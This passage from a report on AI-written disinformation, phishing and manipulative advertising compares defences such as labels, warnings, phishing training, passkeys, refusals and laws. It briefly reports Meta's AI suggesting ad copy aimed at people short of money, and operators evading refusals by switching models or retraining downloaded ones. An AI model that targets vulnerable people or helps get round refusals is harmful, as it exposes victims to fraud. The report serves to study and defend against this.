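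The investment advertisement fails the test. A return of 10% a week compounds to more than 14,000% a year, and nobody who knew that the investment didn't exist would put money into it. The opening line that Meta's AI suggested would also have exploited a weakness, by aiming the offer at people who were short of money. Even without that line, the people who answered Horwitz's advertisement included a man in North Carolina who had been up all night looking for work.

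## What reduces the harm?

The best-supported defence is a way of signing in that leaves a fake website with nothing useful to steal, however convincing the email that led to it. It does nothing for voters or shoppers. A short warning about a chatbot's motives noticeably weakened its political arguments in surveys, but labelling a text as AI-written made almost no difference, and phishing training helps only slightly. Each defence covers only part of the problem:

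| Defence | Disinformation | Phishing and other fraud | Manipulative advertising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label on AI-written text | Little or no effect | Criminals would leave it off | Little evidence |
| Warning about a chatbot's motives | Weakens political arguments | Untested | Untested |
| Phishing training | Not relevant | Small gain | Not relevant |
| Passkeys | Not relevant | Protect logins, not payments | Not relevant |
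| Refusals and account bans | Some effect, until the operator changes models | Same | Little use if the chatbot's maker sells the advertising |
| Law | Reaches platforms more easily than foreign operators | Reaches banks and platforms more easily than gangs | Reaches companies that can be fined |

### Labels and warnings

Lawmakers have often proposed labelling AI-written text in the hope of making readers more critical. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) tested this on 1,601 Americans in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*. Everyone read a message by GPT-4o in favour of a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some participants were told that an expert AI model had written it, some that a human policy expert had, and the rest saw no label. Labelling the messages as AI-written did not make them less persuasive.

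Almost everyone (94.6%) believed the AI label, but it made little difference to how persuasive the messages were. The messages raised support by 9.7 points on average, and the difference between messages with the AI label and those with no label was 0.1 points (95% interval −1.7 to 2.0). Even the largest reduction within that interval would be less than a fifth of the effect. The label also had no clear effect on how accurate people thought the message was or whether they would share it.

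The label called the model an "expert", which may have offset some distrust. Other studies have found that labels have a larger effect. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* describes an experiment in which people judged the same arguments less persuasive when they were labelled as written by an AI. But people can rate an argument poorly and still move towards its conclusion, so the change in their opinions is a better measure of persuasion than their ratings.

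Warning people about the motives behind a chatbot seems to work better. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) told people in a few sentences, before they talked to a chatbot, that someone can prompt a language model to persuade or manipulate, and that it may present only one side of an issue. In two experiments with 3,208 Americans, on housing policy and 15 other political topics, the warning reduced the change in people's views by 48% (95% interval 37% to 60%). Also telling some participants which side the chatbot would argue for added no detectable protection.

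The 48% estimate is less certain than its interval suggests. People without a warning moved by 8.4 points, and the warning reduced that change by about 2 points, or roughly a quarter. This is only a rough check, because the two averages weight the topics differently. The chatbot also usually argued against people's starting position, and extreme answers tend to drift towards the middle when people answer a question twice. If some of the 8.4 points came from that drift, the warning removed more than a quarter of the real persuasion.

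Participants also read the warning immediately before the conversation. Nobody has tested whether it still works weeks later, when someone talks to a propagandist's chatbot that carries no warning. In the experiments on presidential candidates, many voters moved towards the candidate the AI supported even though they knew that the AI would try to persuade them.

#### Warnings also weaken honest chatbots

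DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, found a similar effect when a chatbot was used to correct misconceptions. They had ChatGPT talk to 2,144 Americans about an economic misconception each of them held, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. They instructed it to stay truthful and argue for the consensus among economists. Before the conversation, some people read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed. The strongest version of this message included a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party.

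The strongest message attacking the chatbot reduced persuasion by 28% (95% interval 16% to 40%). Of the people who saw this message, 22% abandoned their misconception completely, compared with 34% of those who saw no message. Those who saw it also wrote more to the chatbot and argued back more. A politician could therefore use such attacks to make supporters less likely to accept accurate corrections.

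Orchinik and Rand found no significant drop in people's general trust in AI, which is encouraging, but they didn't test their warning on a chatbot that was telling people the truth. The quiz experiment with Claude 3.5 Sonnet gives an idea of what is at stake. Honest advice raised people's accuracy by 12 percentage points, and dishonest advice lowered it by 15. Suppose a warning halved both effects. Each misled person would lose 7.5 points less, and each person with an honest adviser would gain 6 points less. The warning would then improve accuracy overall only if more than

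6 / (6 + 7.5) ≈ 44%

of the advice was dishonest. That may be true of a propagandist's website, but it is unlikely to be true of ordinary chatbot use. A warning that helped people tell good advice from bad would avoid this problem, but people struggle to do that on questions they can't check.

### Phishing training

Many employers send their staff fake phishing emails and show a training page to anyone who clicks. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, by Ho, Mirian and colleagues, reports the most informative trial of this training. The trial randomly assigned more than 19,500 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large American hospital system, to one of four kinds of training page or to a control group that saw only an error message. Over eight months in 2023, the trained groups clicked on average 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group.

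The subject of the email mattered much more than the training:

| Subject of the test email | Clicked, no training | Clicked, four trained groups |
|---|---|---|
| Vacation policy | 31.0% | 29.9% to 32.0% |
| Dress code | 30.0% | 26.9% to 27.4% |
| Compromised login | 3.4% | 1.0% to 1.3% |
| Outlook password | 1.6% | 1.5% to 2.4% |

The gain was small partly because people barely looked at the training. More than half of the sessions ended within ten seconds, and people completed only 24% of them. Those who finished an interactive exercise were 19% less likely to click later, but people who finish training may already be more careful.

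A gain of this size hardly slows an attacker who needs just one click. Ho and colleagues estimate that training made people 9.5% less likely to click. The formula in the phishing section gives a 90% chance of at least one click in Braunschweig after about 21 emails tailored by models. The same reduction there would raise that number to about 23.

Rozema and Davis (2025), in *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, studied 12,511 employees of an American financial technology firm and found no significant benefit from mandatory training, with or without interactive exercises. The data don't fully support the title, because the untrained group had only 462 people. The margin of error was about 3 percentage points either way, so the trial could easily have missed a gain as small as the hospital's. It showed more clearly that harder emails got about twice as many clicks as easy ones (15%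 against 7%).

Training may make some people more likely to click on phishing emails. In *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026) analysed 17 rounds of test emails to 19,341 university employees between 2016 and 2020. People who had clicked on one test email clicked on the next 20% of the time, compared with 9% for those who hadn't. Most of that gap came from lasting differences between people, but clicking and then seeing the training page still seemed to raise the chance of clicking again by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. This estimate covers the click and the page together, so it can't show that the page alone did the harm. Hydari and colleagues suspect people learn that a click has no bad consequences. Pages that explained the emotional tricks in the email, or urged people to report it, largely removed the effect.

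Other evidence suggests that most of the benefit of training may come from being reminded. Ho and colleagues describe a study in which employees who only got emails warning of consequences for future failures did as well as those who received training.

#### The analysis of 2.47 million test emails

Training companies report better results. Pistachio's *A Year of Phishing Behaviour in SMB and Mid-Market Organisations* bases its findings on the 648 organisations with complete records on a platform that sent 2,473,158 test emails in a year. Pogorelec (2026), in *Companies may be measuring phishing resilience the wrong way*, reports that clicks fell by 27% between the six-month and twelve-month stages and the number of people giving away login details fell by 41%.

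These figures are weak evidence that the training worked. They start from the six-month stage, when clicks were highest, and the later stages include different organisations and employees. There was also no untrained group to compare against. Reports of suspicious emails fell too, by 19%, although Pistachio presents the rising ratio of reports to clicks as a sign of vigilance.

Encouraging employees to report phishing emails is worthwhile, because a security team that acts quickly can then delete the other copies. In 36% to 55% of the cases examined in Rozema and Davis's trial, an employee reported the email before any colleague in the same group had clicked. Reporting works best when everyone gets the same email. If a language model has written each one differently, the first report is less help in finding the others.

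Czybik and colleagues recommend adding personalised phishing to training and limiting the public information that people can link to an email address. Their experiment tested neither idea, but it gives some reason to doubt that removing a few details would help, because tailored emails were least effective on the people the models had found the most about.

### Filters

Filters can stop a phishing email before anyone has to judge it, but emails written by language models are harder for them to detect. *SoK*, by Chen, Wu and colleagues, tested ten phishing detectors, five from universities and five from industry. Nine did worse on AI-written phishing than on human-written phishing. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing, the best detector for human-written emails fell from 0.78 to 0.53 on AI-written ones. The two sets of emails came from different collections, which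 may explain some of the drop.

An email's wording is a less reliable sign of phishing than it used to be. Among human-written emails, phishing messages used persuasive techniques such as appeals to authority more heavily than legitimate ones did. This difference largely disappeared among AI-written emails, partly because language models also make harmless emails more persuasive. A filter that blocked all AI-written email would also block a lot of ordinary business mail.

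Companies that run language models can look for bad intentions in the instructions people type, before the model writes an email. This works only for services with access to those instructions. An employer's email filter receives only the finished message, so it has to use other signs, such as whether the sender's address and the request fit the organisation's usual procedures.

### Sign-in methods that leave nothing to steal

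A passkey replaces the password with a pair of linked cryptographic keys. The website keeps the public key, and the private key stays on the user's device or in an encrypted store that the user's devices share. When the user signs in, the website sends a random challenge. The user unlocks the device with a fingerprint or PIN, and the device signs the challenge with the private key. The website then checks the signature against the public key.

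Passkeys stop ordinary phishing because each one works only with the web address it was created for. *State of Passkey Authentication in the Wild* (Bhardwaj and Sastry, 2026) gives the example of g00gle.com, spelled with two zeros. A person in a hurry might not notice the zeros, but the device won't use a google.com passkey there. A more persuasive email doesn't help the attacker, because even a reader who believes it has no password to type.

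Codes sent by text message don't give the same protection. A fake site can collect both the code and the password and pass them to the real site within seconds. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) found that all traditional forms of two-step sign-in are "inherently phishable", according to DIGIT. In 2026, the NCSC announced in *Passkeys are more secure than traditional ways to log in* that it would recommend passkeys wherever a service supports them.

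Attackers can target passkeys, for example by relaying a genuine challenge from the real website and getting the victim to sign it. Berladskyy and Aßmuth (2026) conclude in *An Analysis of Attack Vectors Against FIDO2 Authentication* that successful attacks take substantial effort and resources, and that the claim of phishing resistance largely holds.

The bigger weakness is that most websites with passkeys still offer passwords too, as Bhardwaj and Sastry found when they searched the 100,000 most popular sites. A thief's fake page can therefore ask for the password instead. Microsoft's *World Passkey Day* (2026) names account recovery as another way in, because an attacker can pose as a user who has lost access and request new credentials.

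Passkey adoption is speeding up. Forrester's *Microsoft Makes Passkeys Default* (2026) reports that in September Microsoft was to begin automatically enabling passkeys for people who sign in to its business accounts with text messages or phone calls. Microsoft plans to end its own text and voice sign-in services by February 2027.

Passkeys would not have helped the bookkeeper in the first section, who sends the money from a genuine account. They also don't protect the victim of a romance-baiting scam, who wants to make the payment. The bank's check on the payee's name might have helped the bookkeeper, or a call to the roofing supplier on a number the firm already had.

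### What the makers of models can do

A developer can train its model to refuse harmful requests, and can also watch for misuse and close the accounts responsible. Refusals vary widely between models. In the conspiracy experiments, GPT-5.2 mostly declined to promote the theory but competing models did not, so a propagandist can switch to a model that complies.

Phishing requests are harder for a model to refuse, because many look innocent. The tailored emails in Braunschweig were mostly academic invitations, and a model that refused to write those would be of little use to a university. Monitoring can reveal more, because a company can see when one user asks for thousands of invitations from invented professors. Monitoring has let OpenAI and Anthropic shut down influence operations, some before they found an audience, though several operators came back.

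These efforts are largely voluntary. In *Information manipulation in the age of generative artificial intelligence*, a briefing for the European Parliament, Bentzen (2025) notes concern that election observers may not be able to rely on them after leadership changes at technology companies.

#### Should persuasion hold up a release?

Developers also test how persuasive models are before release, but they disagree about whether persuasion is one of the most serious risks. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of December 2023 tracked persuasion alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and model autonomy. One test compared a model's arguments with human replies from a Reddit forum where people ask others to change their minds. In another, the model played a con artist trying to get money from a second model.

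In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks tracked under its Preparedness Framework. The revised framework focuses on severe harms that meet several criteria, including that the damage would be sudden or irreversible. OpenAI said it would address persuasion through its usage rules, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. That September, by contrast, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, with a threshold for models that someone could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour substantially and systematically in high-stakes situations.

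A threshold in a safety framework can delay a release until the company has added protections, whereas usage rules and investigations apply once people are using the model. The field evidence partly supports OpenAI's choice, since eight weeks of secret arguments barely moved opinions and most exposed operations reached few people. The support is weaker for fraud, where a victim may lose their savings in one afternoon and never recover them.

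Either company could also measure the wrong thing if, like most of the research, it tests only whether people's opinions change, not what they do.

#### Models that anyone can download

Once people can run a model on their own computers, its developer can't see their requests or close their accounts, and they can train the model not to refuse. The developer's main chance to prevent misuse is therefore when deciding whether to publish the model.

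Such models can be useful without being the best available, as the levers experiment and the phishing emails in Braunschweig showed. Banning operators from commercial services still slows them down and shows investigators what they were doing, but a group with modest technical skills can do without those services.

In advertising, the company that would have to stop a model from steering users may be earning money from the steering. Users who suspect this can protect themselves to some extent by asking for a neutral comparison.

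### Laws

The European Union has the most specific rules. Since February 2025, Article 5 of its AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a choice they would not otherwise have made, and causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. A related ban covers systems that exploit someone's age, disability, or social or economic situation. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

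The requirement of significant harm excludes much of what the experiments measured. A chatbot that steers the runner towards a sponsored pair of decent shoes probably causes too little harm to meet it. One that pushes a payday loan on someone in financial trouble is much more likely to meet it. It is less clear whether changing a person's vote counts as harm to that person at all.

The Act's transparency rules began to apply in August 2026. Companies must make sure people know when they are talking to an AI, and publishers must disclose AI-written text on matters of public interest unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. These rules help people who want to know what they are reading. But based on the evidence about labels, they are unlikely to make the text much less persuasive, and covert operations will ignore them.

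A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 sets out how developers of large models can comply with the Act. It requires signatories to assess their most capable models for four risks, including harmful manipulation. OpenAI signed it, so it must assess in Europe a risk that it had just removed from its own framework. Google and Anthropic also signed, while Meta refused. The European Commission gained the power to enforce the Act's underlying obligations in August 2026.

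A separate EU regulation on political advertising has applied since October 2025. Political advertisements must carry a label that identifies the sponsor, and advertisers may use personal data to target them online only with people's explicit consent. Google and Meta responded by ending political advertising in the EU. That removed two major channels for paid persuasion, but it does little about fake accounts that post for free.

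The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to reduce risks to elections and public debate. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million under this law, partly because X's paid blue ticks misled people about whether accounts were genuine and its advertisement archive was too hard for outsiders to search. Both failings make it easier for propagandists and scammers to hide, whether or not they use AI.

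#### The United States

American federal law covers these misuses mainly through older rules against fraud and deception. Since April 2024, a Federal Trade Commission rule has let the agency seek penalties from people who impersonate businesses or government bodies. The Federal Communications Commission fined a political consultant $6 million over calls in January 2024 that faked President Biden's voice to discourage people from voting in New Hampshire's primary. A New Hampshire jury later acquitted the consultant of criminal charges.

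Some states have more specific laws. Since 2019, California has prohibited people from using a bot that hides its artificial identity to deceive someone into buying something or to influence their vote. The law doesn't limit persuasion by chatbots that disclose what they are, and such chatbots were very persuasive in the experiments. A Texas ban on AI systems intended to incite self-harm, violence or crime took effect in January 2026. The future of state laws is uncertain because in December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

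States can also use ordinary consumer law, as Rhode Island is doing in its lawsuit against Meta over scam advertisements. Suing a platform is more practical than pursuing a gang in another country, and a platform that risks paying for fraud has a reason to prevent it. Britain gives banks a similar incentive by requiring them to reimburse many victims who were tricked into sending money, whether or not the scammer used a language model.
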